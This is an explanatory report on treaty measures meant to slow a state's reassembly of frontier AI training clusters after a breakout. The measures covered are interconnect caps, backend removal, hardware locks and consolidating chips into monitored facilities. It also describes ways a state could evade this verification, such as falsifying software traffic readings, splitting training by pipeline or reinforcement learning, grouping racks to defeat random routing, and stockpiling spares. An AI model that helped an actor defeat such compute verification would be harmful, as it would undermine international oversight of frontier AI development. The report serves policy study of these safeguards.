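# Physical and architectural measures to slow the reassembly of frontier AI training capacity

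## What a training cluster is, and what slowing its reassembly means

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors working at once. Because this equipment is scarce and conspicuous, several groups of researchers have proposed an international cap on the size of training runs, modelled on the treaties that once limited warships and missiles. A cap would leave most of the equipment intact, so a state that later quit the agreement could use it for training again. Some proposals therefore cover the hardware as well. States could restrict the links between processors, gather the processors in monitored buildings or scatter them over separate sites, store key components apart, or destroy what they do not need. These measures are all meant to lengthen the time between a state's decision to leave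 and the day it again has a working frontier cluster. How much time they add depends on what a cluster consists of and which parts a state would have to restore before training could start.

### From chip to campus

A training cluster is built from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts commonly convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, because a chip this fast would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data.

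The weights of a frontier model, the numbers adjusted during training, do not fit in the memory of one chip. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* envisions serving a model of roughly six trillion weights on a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators with 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. That is about 188 gigabytes per chip, so even at one byte per weight, a single copy of the model needs at least 32 chips. Chips that share a copy constantly exchange intermediate results, so they need very fast links. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the links inside a well-equipped machine of A100s, Nvidia's generation before the H100, at about 600 gigabytes per second, while the Ethernet link between its two test machines could carry 12.5 gigabytes per second.

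Each rack connects to two networks. The backend network joins racks to one another through dedicated switches and cables, mainly for training. The frontend network carries prompts, answers and files, and connects the racks to storage and the outside world. Some operators also use the backend to pass intermediate results between racks while serving users, but a data centre that only answered requests could do most of its work without a backend network. Engineers call all the links between chips, both within and between racks, the interconnect.

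All this equipment uses so much electricity, and gives off so much heat, that it needs a building designed around it, with substations and transformers to bring in power and chillers, pumps and pipes to remove heat. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems. It estimates that the leading system in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 accelerators, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts, about as much power as 250,000 households. Those figures date quickly, because the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. On that trend, the largest system in December 2026 would be about five times as fast as Colossus was in March 2025.

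### One step of training

Training changes a model's weights through many thousands of small corrections. The operator usually loads identical copies of the model onto many groups of chips and gives each copy a different slice of the training text.

1. In the forward pass, each copy works through its slice and predicts the next piece of text at every position. A comparison with the real text yields a measure of error.
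2. In the backward pass, each copy works back through its layers and calculates, for every weight, how a small change would alter the error. The resulting set of corrections is the gradient.
3. The copies exchange their gradients over the network and average them, an operation that engineers call an all-reduce.
4. Every copy applies the same averaged correction, and the next step begins.

In symbols, the new weights are

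w′ = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where w stands for the old weights, g₁ to g_N for the gradients from the N copies, and η for a small number that fixes the size of the correction. The average is what binds the copies into one training run. Without it each copy would drift off on its own slice of data, and the operator would finish with a thousand weak models instead of one strong one. The average is also expensive to obtain. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, each copy has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes at every step.

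Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs only forward passes. Each copy of the model takes in a prompt and returns an answer independently of the other copies. The chips within one copy still exchange a lot of data, but an operator could isolate each copy from the rest with little effect on users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the difference on two machines with two A100s each. Training sustained about one gigabyte a second between the machines, while inference averaged about ten kilobytes a second, a hundred thousand times less. A frontier cluster has far more than four chips, and the inference figure would rise with the number of requests. But the gap comes from the structure of the two computations, and there is no reason to expect it to vanish at scale as long as training follows the four steps above.

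Training is not always sharply distinct from inference. Researchers have developed low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model improves by practicing tasks, also blurs the distinction because it alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and correcting weights.

### What a compute cap would forbid

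A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. An inspector can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that peak reached in practice, and the running time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that predate the agreement, since many of those are already public and nobody can recall them. Any cluster of more than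 sixteen H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. This limit fits the training thresholds, since sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Developers had already exceeded the upper threshold when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to leave room for better algorithms, which on historical trends cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. They also say negotiators could pick other numbers.

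On the assumptions used for the sixteen chips, the 200,000 accelerators of Colossus would pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half. A run a thousand times larger, at 10^27, would take them about 58 days. Once a cluster of that size is running, the threshold provides almost no warning, so most of the time other states have to respond would have to come before the cluster works or during the run. Scher and colleagues' draft lets existing chips continue serving existing models, and they list among the objections that this might let a state break out too quickly for others to stop it.

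No such cap is in force. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither commitment limits the size of a training run.

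### Breakout and the secret project

A party can violate a cap secretly or openly, and the remedies differ. A secret violator might misreport what a known data centre is doing, or hide chips or a whole data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification along these lines. Inspectors have to check the declared uses, account for the remaining use of known data centres, and make sure that no hidden stock of chips exists. Monitoring devices, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services all help them do this.

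In a breakout, a state openly abandons the cap and races to train a prohibited model before others can respond. Better detection does little against this, because the violator is not hiding. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they fall back on export controls, diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. These responses take time to work, and the physical measures are meant to provide that time. A state might also combine covert and open violation by stockpiling spare switches and preparing a building under an innocent description, then renouncing the agreement only when it was ready. Part of the reassembly time would then have passed before other states began to respond.

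A treaty might also let members withdraw lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a compute cap, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A short period suits a member that needs to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider, which is the case Finke had in mind, but a state that feared breakout by another member would want a long one. A state in a hurry can break its promise to give notice, but it would still have to replace any missing cables. Physical measures involve the same tension, though, because if every party has accepted them, they slow both the state that quit and any state that wants to respond by resuming its own training.

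*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to think about how much time would be enough. It presents an economic model of a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and centers on the response window, the time a country has to act once its rival moves. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Total computing capacity doubles every six months, so any later dash for the frontier goes faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years in. The agreement remains worth keeping for both countries until month 18.9, when the response window has become so short that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

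These figures depend on a scenario and on assumed national payoffs. Gan models a secret advance rather than an open withdrawal, but the same mechanism applies to both. If chip stocks keep growing under a cap, a larger cluster will finish a given training run sooner, so a physical delay that seemed long enough when the agreement was signed may be too short a few years later.

### The stages of reassembly

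Reassembly time is the time from the decision to break out until a working frontier training cluster exists. It has five stages, and different physical measures affect different stages. The MIRI draft defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips, so a treaty modeled on it could in principle cover most of these stages.

The state must first release or obtain the hardware. If its chips are sealed in a monitored hall, it may only need to send the inspectors home and cut the seals. If an agreement has removed or destroyed some components, the state has to buy, seize or manufacture new ones, which could take longer than all the other stages. Next it must move any equipment that is not already at the cluster's site. The site needs power and cooling on the scale described above, which an existing data centre has, unlike an empty warehouse.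 Technicians then connect the machines with switches and cabling for the backend network, and finally test the cluster. In standard training every copy of the model waits for the slowest one at each step, so a few faulty chips or badly seated cables can hold back the whole cluster until someone finds them.

A state would not work through these stages one after another. It would send electricians to the site on the first day, while the lorries were still loading. The effect is easiest to see in an invented example, with durations that are purely illustrative. Suppose that a state needs one week to release its chips, three to move them, eight to restore power and cooling at the new site, four to connect the machines and two to test them. These add up to 18 weeks. But the work on power can go on during the release and the move, while connection has to wait for both. The reassembly time is therefore

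R = max(release + move, power) + connect + test = max(1 + 3, 8) + 4 + 2 = 14 weeks.

Project managers call the longest chain of stages, which determines the total time, the critical path. Here it consists of power, connection and testing. The release and the move together have four weeks of slack, so a measure that adds no more than four weeks to them does not delay the reassembly.

| Change to the invented example | Weeks added to the stage | Reassembly time | Delay gained |
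|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 weeks | 0 |
| The move takes 6 weeks instead of 3 | 3 | 14 weeks | 0 |
| The move takes 10 weeks instead of 3 | 7 | 17 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Connection takes 8 weeks instead of 4 | 4 | 18 weeks | 4 weeks |

Preparation can change which path is longest. If the state has quietly equipped the new site so that power takes two weeks instead of eight, the longest path runs through the release and the move, and the whole job takes ten weeks. Doubling the time for the move, which added no delay before, would now add three weeks. The delay a measure adds therefore depends on the other measures in force and on what the state has done in advance. The state might also begin training on the first few thousand chips while technicians connect the rest, in which case the longest path overstates the delay.

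Training takes further time after the cluster is reassembled. The developer partly chooses how much, because waiting for faster chips and starting later can often give a better result than starting a long run at once. If hardware, algorithms and budgets together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run that must end on a given date is 1/g. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses yearly growth factors of 1.37 for chip performance per dollar, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending. The natural logarithms of these factors add up to a g of about 2.67 a year, so the best length is about four and a half months. Under a cap, progress would be slower, so longer runs would make sense. But a state in the middle of a breakout has a more pressing reason to keep its run short, because other states may act against it before the run ends.

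### Four yardsticks

The physical measures are so different that comparing them requires common criteria. The four most important are how much delay a measure adds, how easily others can see a state undoing it, how hard it is to undo, and how much it costs in normal times.

The added delay is the increase in reassembly time along the longest path. It makes sense to estimate it for a state that has planned its exit, since a government that intends to race is unlikely to wait until it leaves to start planning.

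The sooner other states notice that a cluster is being reassembled, the more time they have to act before the training run ends. If R is the reassembly time, T the length of the training run and D the time that passes before others notice, they have R + T − D in which to act. With the example's 14-week reassembly and an eight-week training run, they have 21 weeks if they notice after one week, but only 12 if they notice after ten. A modest delay that inspectors can observe can therefore give other states more time to act than a longer one hidden from them.

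Difficulty of reversal concerns what a state needs to undo a measure, as distinct from how long that takes. A government that has kept spare cables and trained crews can restore a network with its own resources, and can do it faster if it has rehearsed. It needs a chip factory or a willing foreign supplier to replace chips it has destroyed. Two measures may therefore have the same estimated delay even though the state can shorten only one of them by preparing, because the other depends on people it does not control.

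The last criterion is the burden a measure imposes in normal times, which covers money, slower or more expensive AI services, and scientific work that the remaining hardware can no longer do. Everyone who uses the hardware bears this burden for as long as the cap holds, whether or not any state ever breaks out. Measures that are harder to reverse tend to be more burdensome. Keeping removed equipment intact and nearby, for example, burdens its owner little but also allows it to be reinstalled quickly.

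## The case for limiting the links between chips

An interconnect limit restricts only the connections that let thousands of accelerators train one model together, and leaves every accelerator powered and in place. Copies of a model exchange gradients at every step of training but almost nothing during inference. Advocates therefore argue that capping traffic between groups of chips at a level between the two should block large training runs without affecting AI services. They also argue that the cap would address the objection that chips left running under a treaty allow a quick breakout.

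Whether there is room for such a cap is a matter of arithmetic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin work it through for DeepSeek-R1, whose gradient of 671 billion numbers comes to 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. If a step takes ten seconds, which is the right order of magnitude, sending one gradient and receiving another averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second. For inference they take a rack of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second, a high figure for current hardware. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, and with light compression it fits into two bytes:

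72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second, or 1.4 megabytes.

Training needs roughly 10¹¹ bytes a second and inference roughly 10⁶, so training would still need at least 10,000 times as much if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten. Training traffic grows with the number of weights in the model, whereas inference traffic grows with the amount of text going in and out, which is small by data-centre standards even for a very busy rack.

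### From the Fixed Set to the backend network

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the idea in January 2024 while looking for chips that the United States could safely exempt from its export controls. Their Fixed Set is a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to network with other chips. A buyer could run models on a Fixed Set but could not combine a thousand of them into a training cluster.

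In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed applying the limit in the data centre instead of at the factory. They would keep fast links within a "pod" of about 128 chips and put special equipment on the links between pods, so that operators could add the limit to chips already in use. The equipment would have a physical switch with one position for ordinary speed and another for a very low speed. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing any code, weights or data, which companies and governments guard most closely.

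To find a suitable cap, Sarbakysh and Moskvin took Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its gradient is about 810 gigabytes, and a pod of 128 H100s needs about 6.2 seconds to process its share of the text for one step, so ordinary training requires 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, they scaled up a speed that Meta had reported for 16 chips. A full pod would read about 40,000 tokens a second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. The ratio is much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, mostly because they assumed far faster inference for that model. Faster inference raises the traffic that a cap has to let through, so a cap chosen in one year may be too tight a few years later.

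Scher and Thiergart then allowed generously for low-communication training, which they guessed might cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggested an illustrative limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second each way, intended to slow even such a run a hundredfold while still letting the tokens through.

A developer can also spread a training run over many pods without exchanging gradients at every step. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds one block of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the pod with the next block. This narrows the gap considerably. A token entering Llama takes 17 bits, while its intermediate result is a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits. Scher and Thiergart imagined an operator who claims to be serving users from 128 pods but is training one very deep model across all of them. Under their limit,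 the results for 12.5 tokens a second could pass from pod to pod, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Meta trained Llama on about 2.6 million tokens a second.

By 2026 the limit had become part of a full political programme. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", which recommends how the United States and China could delay AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that chips would move into licensed and inspected data centres, and that the technology for checking on them would take one or two years to develop. Operators would physically remove the backend network and cap traffic on the frontend.

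Removing the backend is attractive because inspectors can see whether a network is missing more easily than they can judge what it carries. But removal would achieve little without also capping the frontend. At 400 gigabits a second per chip, the backend of a 72-chip rack can move 3.6 terabytes a second. The frontend of a modern rack is slower, at roughly one terabyte a second, but it could still deliver the whole gradient of DeepSeek-R1 in less than two seconds, which fits within a ten-second training step. With a cap of ten megabytes a second, the same delivery would take 37 hours.

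### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on their two machines with two A100s each. For the prohibited activity, they further trained two published language models, a Llama with 8 billion weights and a Mixtral with 3.7 billion. The Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For the permitted activity, they used a larger Llama to answer text requests and two other models to turn captions into pictures and five-second videos. A small program on each machine counted the bytes crossing the link and sent a reading every 15 seconds to a database, which raised an alarm if the traffic was too high.

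Both training runs averaged between two and three gigabytes a second, somewhat more than in the pair's introductory demonstration, while text inference stayed near ten kilobytes a second. Traffic from pictures and videos was manageable, which had been a worry because their files are much larger than text. Traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second when the chips generated one picture every two seconds. Videos produced less because the chips took so long to compute each clip.

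Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of one megabyte per second. They used it mainly as an alarm threshold, but added that enforcing it as a hard limit would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. In their data, one ordinary training run moved more than ten terabytes between the machines, which takes less than an hour and a half at two gigabytes per second and about 116 days at one megabyte per second.

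The pair state the limit in two ways. Their proposed inspection procedure has a default of 1 to 10 megabits a second, while their results give one megabyte a second, which is 8 megabits and so near the top of that range. The lower end of the range, 125 kilobytes a second, would have blocked the picture server. They also set an alarm for more than two gigabytes in any hour, an average of 0.56 megabytes a second. For steady traffic, the alarm is stricter than the one-megabyte limit.

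The prototype's most serious weakness is that it runs entirely in software on the machines of the party under inspection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an average developer could easily falsify the readings, let alone a state. The prototype also monitored only the main network connection and the links inside each machine, so it would have missed traffic through a second network card. The test used four chips and small models, far below the scale of a frontier cluster. The experiment confirms the direction that the arithmetic predicts under easy conditions, but it provides little evidence about how well a determined government could evade the monitoring.

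Even an honest operator would have trouble loading a model, because a machine has to receive the weights before it can answer anything. In the prototype, this exceeded the limit every time. Scher and Thiergart calculated that Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load through their one-megabit link. They suggest letting the switch run at full speed every 48 hours or so. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose sending the weights from a server that the inspectors trust, after checking that the model is permitted. They also point out that loading is a one-way transfer, whereas training needs traffic both ways, so the limit could be looser for incoming traffic than for outgoing traffic.

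Some kinds of training might stay within the limit. The alarm detected a low-communication run that exchanged updates only every 500 steps, but better methods may evade it. Reinforcement learning is a more immediate concern because it consists largely of inference. An operator could have thousands of capped racks generate practice answers, send them out as ordinary text and update the weights on a small cluster elsewhere. The operator would still have to load the new weights back into the racks, which takes over two weeks for DeepSeek-R1 at one megabyte a second but might take minutes during an authorised loading window. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this scenario.

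### A model too large for its rack

Lucid Computing adds memory as another obstacle. The company is developing a product based on this design, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It produced the underlying figures with an AI research tool, and nobody had built the system or tried to defeat it when Lucid published the figures.

In Lucid's design, each rack has little more memory than it needs to serve the largest permitted model, which has six trillion weights. The prohibited model is ten times as large. Training also needs more memory per weight than inference, because the chips must store gradients and other working data, and Lucid puts the total for training the prohibited model at 480 terabytes. A rack has only about 30 terabytes, even counting its slower memory. The model would therefore have to be spread over at least 16 racks, and its intermediate results would have to cross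 the capped links between them.

Lucid would also route every request to a random rack. An ordinary user would not notice where an answer came from, but a pipeline depends on each result reaching the rack that holds the next block of layers. If one rack in sixteen holds that block, a result has to be sent sixteen times on average before it arrives. Lucid combines these effects in a formula for the minimum slowdown:

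slowdown ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here τ is the number of tokens a rack could process each second without the limit (12,000), S is the number of blocks (16), b is the number of bytes that cross a boundary for each token (8,192 after fourfold compression), f is the fraction of racks holding the right block (1/16) and β is the cap (125 million bytes a second). The factor 2(S − 1) is the number of crossings per token, since each token crosses every boundary once on the forward pass and once on the backward pass. These values give a slowdown of about 377 times, and Lucid's headline figure is at least 350 times. Without the compression, the slowdown would be about 1,500 times.

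The estimate depends most on the routing being random. If the operator is allowed to choose which racks sit behind which router, it can put all the racks with the same block behind one router. Every result then arrives on the first attempt, f rises to 1, and the slowdown falls to about 25. Lucid acknowledges this and proposes that auditors randomly reassign the racks from time to time. Under the formula, raising the cap tenfold would also divide the slowdown by ten.

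The figure also does not apply to a model that can train inside one rack. On Lucid's assumptions, a rack performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second during training, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days without traffic to other racks. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs at that total. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same rack 110 years. Limits on links between racks can therefore support a cap at the scale of today's frontier, but a cap as low as MIRI's would need much smaller groups of chips or some other kind of monitoring.

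The proposed limits differ greatly, even after conversion to the same units.

| Limit | Group of chips | Each way, per group | Per chip | Time to send a 1.34-terabyte gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400-gigabit backend links) | 72 | 3.6 terabytes/s | 50 gigabytes/s | 0.4 seconds |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 megabytes/s | 1.7 megabytes/s | 3 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 megabyte/s | 500 kilobytes/s | 15.5 days |
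| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kilobytes/s | 1 kilobyte/s | 124 days |

Lucid's limit is almost 1,800 times looser per chip than Scher and Thiergart's. Part of the difference comes from faster chips, but most of it comes from the kind of traffic each limit has to allow. Scher and Thiergart allowed only for text, while Lucid allowed for users who upload a lot of images. Lucid estimated that this could require 30 to 60 megabytes a second per rack, then doubled the upper figure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype supports the looser approach. If every pair of chips in a 72-chip rack produced pictures at the rate they measured, the rack would send out about 25 megabytes a second, so their one-megabyte limit for a small machine would be too low for a large one.

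### Slowing a run and delaying a breakout

All these slowdowns apply to training while the limit is in force. A state training in secret would have to leave the limit in place, since removing it would expose the training. At Lucid's 350-fold slowdown, an eight-week run would take about 54 years. Further slowing eventually gains little, because some chips will escape monitoring altogether. Plan A's optimistic estimate is that these would make up 0.1 per cent of the world's computing capacity. If so, once the monitored chips train a thousand times more slowly than normal, the hidden ones are about as useful to a cheat as all the monitored ones together.

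A state that has openly quit is in a different position, because it can remove the limit. If s is the slowdown, T the normal length of the training run and R the time needed to restore the links, the state can begin at once and finish after s × T, or restore the links first and finish after R + T. It will choose the shorter:

time to a finished model = min(s × T, R + T)

In the invented example used earlier, connecting the machines took four weeks and testing them took two. If restoring the links (R) also takes six weeks and training at full speed (T) takes eight, restoring the links first is quicker than training with them limited whenever the slowdown (s) exceeds 1.75. The state then has its model after 14 weeks, however large the slowdown. The prototype and the Lucid estimate are evidence about s, but the delay to a breakout depends almost entirely on R, which depends on how the limit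 is built.

### Three depths

The shallowest limit is a software setting. It is cheap and quick to introduce, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a few weeks of engineering would be enough, but a state that left the treaty could remove it in an afternoon. Scher and Thiergart's switch is a physical device, but it is also easy to reverse because it is designed to go back to full speed. They acknowledge that such a limit would be very easy to abandon after a change of government or priorities, and compare this to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Such limits may be a good way to catch secret training, but they add almost nothing to the reassembly time.

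At the next depth, operators remove the cables and switches. To reverse this, the state has to find the parts, connect every rack and test the result, which accounts for the six weeks in the example. Other states have a fair chance of seeing this work, because crews and deliveries arrive at a known building. Expelling the inspectors beforehand would itself be a warning. However, a stockpile of spares would shorten the delay, and data-centre switches and optical cables are commercial goods with many ordinary uses.

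Plan A belongs at this depth, but its frontend is a weak point. Suppose that the operators have removed the backend completely and that devices at the edge of each rack limit the frontend to ten megabytes a second. A state that quits only has to bypass those devices to get a network of about a terabyte a second per rack. It could then train a model of DeepSeek-R1's size by standard methods with a tolerable loss of speed, and rebuild the backend during the first run. Removing the backend therefore delays a breakout much less than it appears to, unless the operators also replace the fast frontend cards and cables with slow ones. Scher and Thiergart envisage special low-speed cables, with supply-chain checks to prevent anyone from secretly supplying faster ones. They also calculate that a hidden link no faster than a 5G phone could be enough for a pod to join a training run, so the pods might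 need metal enclosures to block radio signals.

The deepest limit is in the chip itself, as in the original Fixed Set. The manufacturer can build it in two ways, which differ in how hard they are for a state to undo. It can leave out the circuits for fast outside links, as Nvidia partly did in the slower chips it designed for export to China, or it can include the circuits and lock them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a lock, a rule in the chips that sets the maximum number of accelerators anyone can connect. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes tamper-resistant hardware that could enforce such rules and let the parties change them only jointly. Its central part, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls a guarantee processor,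 sits beside the AI chip and lets the chip's owner prove to others what the chip has done and what it will be able to do. In some versions, the chip is in an enclosure that destroys it if anyone tries to open the enclosure.

| Depth of the limit | What a state that quits has to do | What it needs for this |
|---|---|---|
| Software setting or switch | Change the setting and restart | Access to its own machines |
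| Cables and switches removed | Refit and test the network | Spare parts and crews, or a supplier |
| Links locked in the chip | Break the lock on many thousands of chips | A method of attack, and chips to practise on |
| Links missing from the chip | Obtain different chips | A chip factory or a willing supplier |

A lock's value depends on how well it resists an owner with a laboratory and no inspectors in the building. The state can look for a flaw long before it quits, using a few chips that it reports as broken, and one flaw may unlock every chip of the same design. The search may be short if one of the state's own companies designed the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones policy proposals rely on remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective.

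If chips are made without the circuits for full links, a state cannot unlock those links later. It would have to order other chips and wait for them, which takes several months even for a country with its own advanced factories and a finished design, and could take years for one without. This is the only version of the limit that a government cannot defeat by stockpiling cables. But it does not affect chips already sold, which still have their full links and could make up a frontier cluster on their own. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the guarantee processor could be ready for fitting to existing chips in under two years. The link circuits, however, cannot be taken out of existing chips, so the parties would have to remove the old chips or wait for them to wear out.

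Permanent limits also have a drawback. Scher and Thiergart count easy reversal as an advantage as well as a weakness, because the parties might one day agree that larger training runs had become safe and want to resume them. With removable equipment, they could do so by changing the cables. Chips made without fast links would remain usable for inference until they failed, but the parties would need to buy a second stock for training.

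## The case for gathering chips into a few monitored facilities

Someone has to check that removed cables have not been reinstalled and that locked chips have not been unlocked, which is impossible across thousands of separate buildings. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore start by bringing nearly all AI chips into declared data centres under inspection. They argue that this also protects against breakout, because other states could watch a limited number of sites closely and disable them if necessary.

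### What the draft would require

Article V of the draft applies to any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. The threshold is low for a data centre, since three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed it just by being in the same building.

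Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster in its territory and place it in a facility declared to the agreement's technical body. By the same deadline, it would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days. To move chips, even between its own sites, a government would have to give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

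Most of the hardware would stay where it is. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally remain in place and in private ownership once they had cameras and tamper-evident equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order a state to consolidate further.

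The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That is fast enough for a surprise visit but too slow to give the first warning of a training run that exceeds the draft's limit, since a cluster the size of Colossus would pass it in under an hour and a half. That warning would have to come from the cameras and resident inspectors that another article provides for.

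### Why sixteen chips

The limit of 16 follows from the thresholds for training runs. At 8-bit precision an H100 is twice as fast as at 16-bit. If a training run achieves half the 8-bit peak, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, sixteen chips together perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Sixteen H100s running at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days, and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. An owner outside the system could therefore train small models freely but would find a prohibited run impractical. Few hobbyists would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

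By the same calculation, sixteen chips would take only 73 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models, and no inspector would know that the chips exist. Scher and colleagues accept that the sixteen-chip limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight. Better algorithms would also require a lower limit. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and below two after the second to give the same protection. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on training methods.

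The exact limit matters less for a breakout at the frontier. A state that wanted to assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents entirely from unmonitored sets of 16 would have to collect them from 6,250 places. The limit mainly ensures that the chips left unmonitored are too scattered to be put to use quickly.

### Finding them

A lower limit is also harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one of 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100, and their timetable reflects this difficulty.

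| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target date for registration | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The last row conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster. If inspectors took two years to find a cluster of just under 100 chips, it could by then have completed six prohibited runs. However, none of these runs would be close to the frontier, and the timetable starts with the largest sites, which a state would need for a breakout.

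Investigators would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, and interview the people who build and cool data centres. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before any cooling. A state could try to hide this load behind another industry that uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.

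The AI Futures Project describes a similar scheme in *Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike the deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 summary, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. Each could send auditors to the other's licensed data centres, called "whitesites". The AI Futures Project estimates, according to the same summary, that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

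That figure is a forecast of how well a search would go, and no government has yet attempted one. The 1.5 per cent that might stay hidden is fifteen times the plan's optimistic estimate of 0.1 per cent, and Scher and colleagues point out that the absolute number of hidden chips is what matters. In a national stock of ten million H100-equivalents, 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 78 days if they worked as one cluster. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with this much hardware would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a state that has openly quit the agreement no longer has to keep its hidden chips apart, and can add them to the ones it has just taken back from the inspectors.

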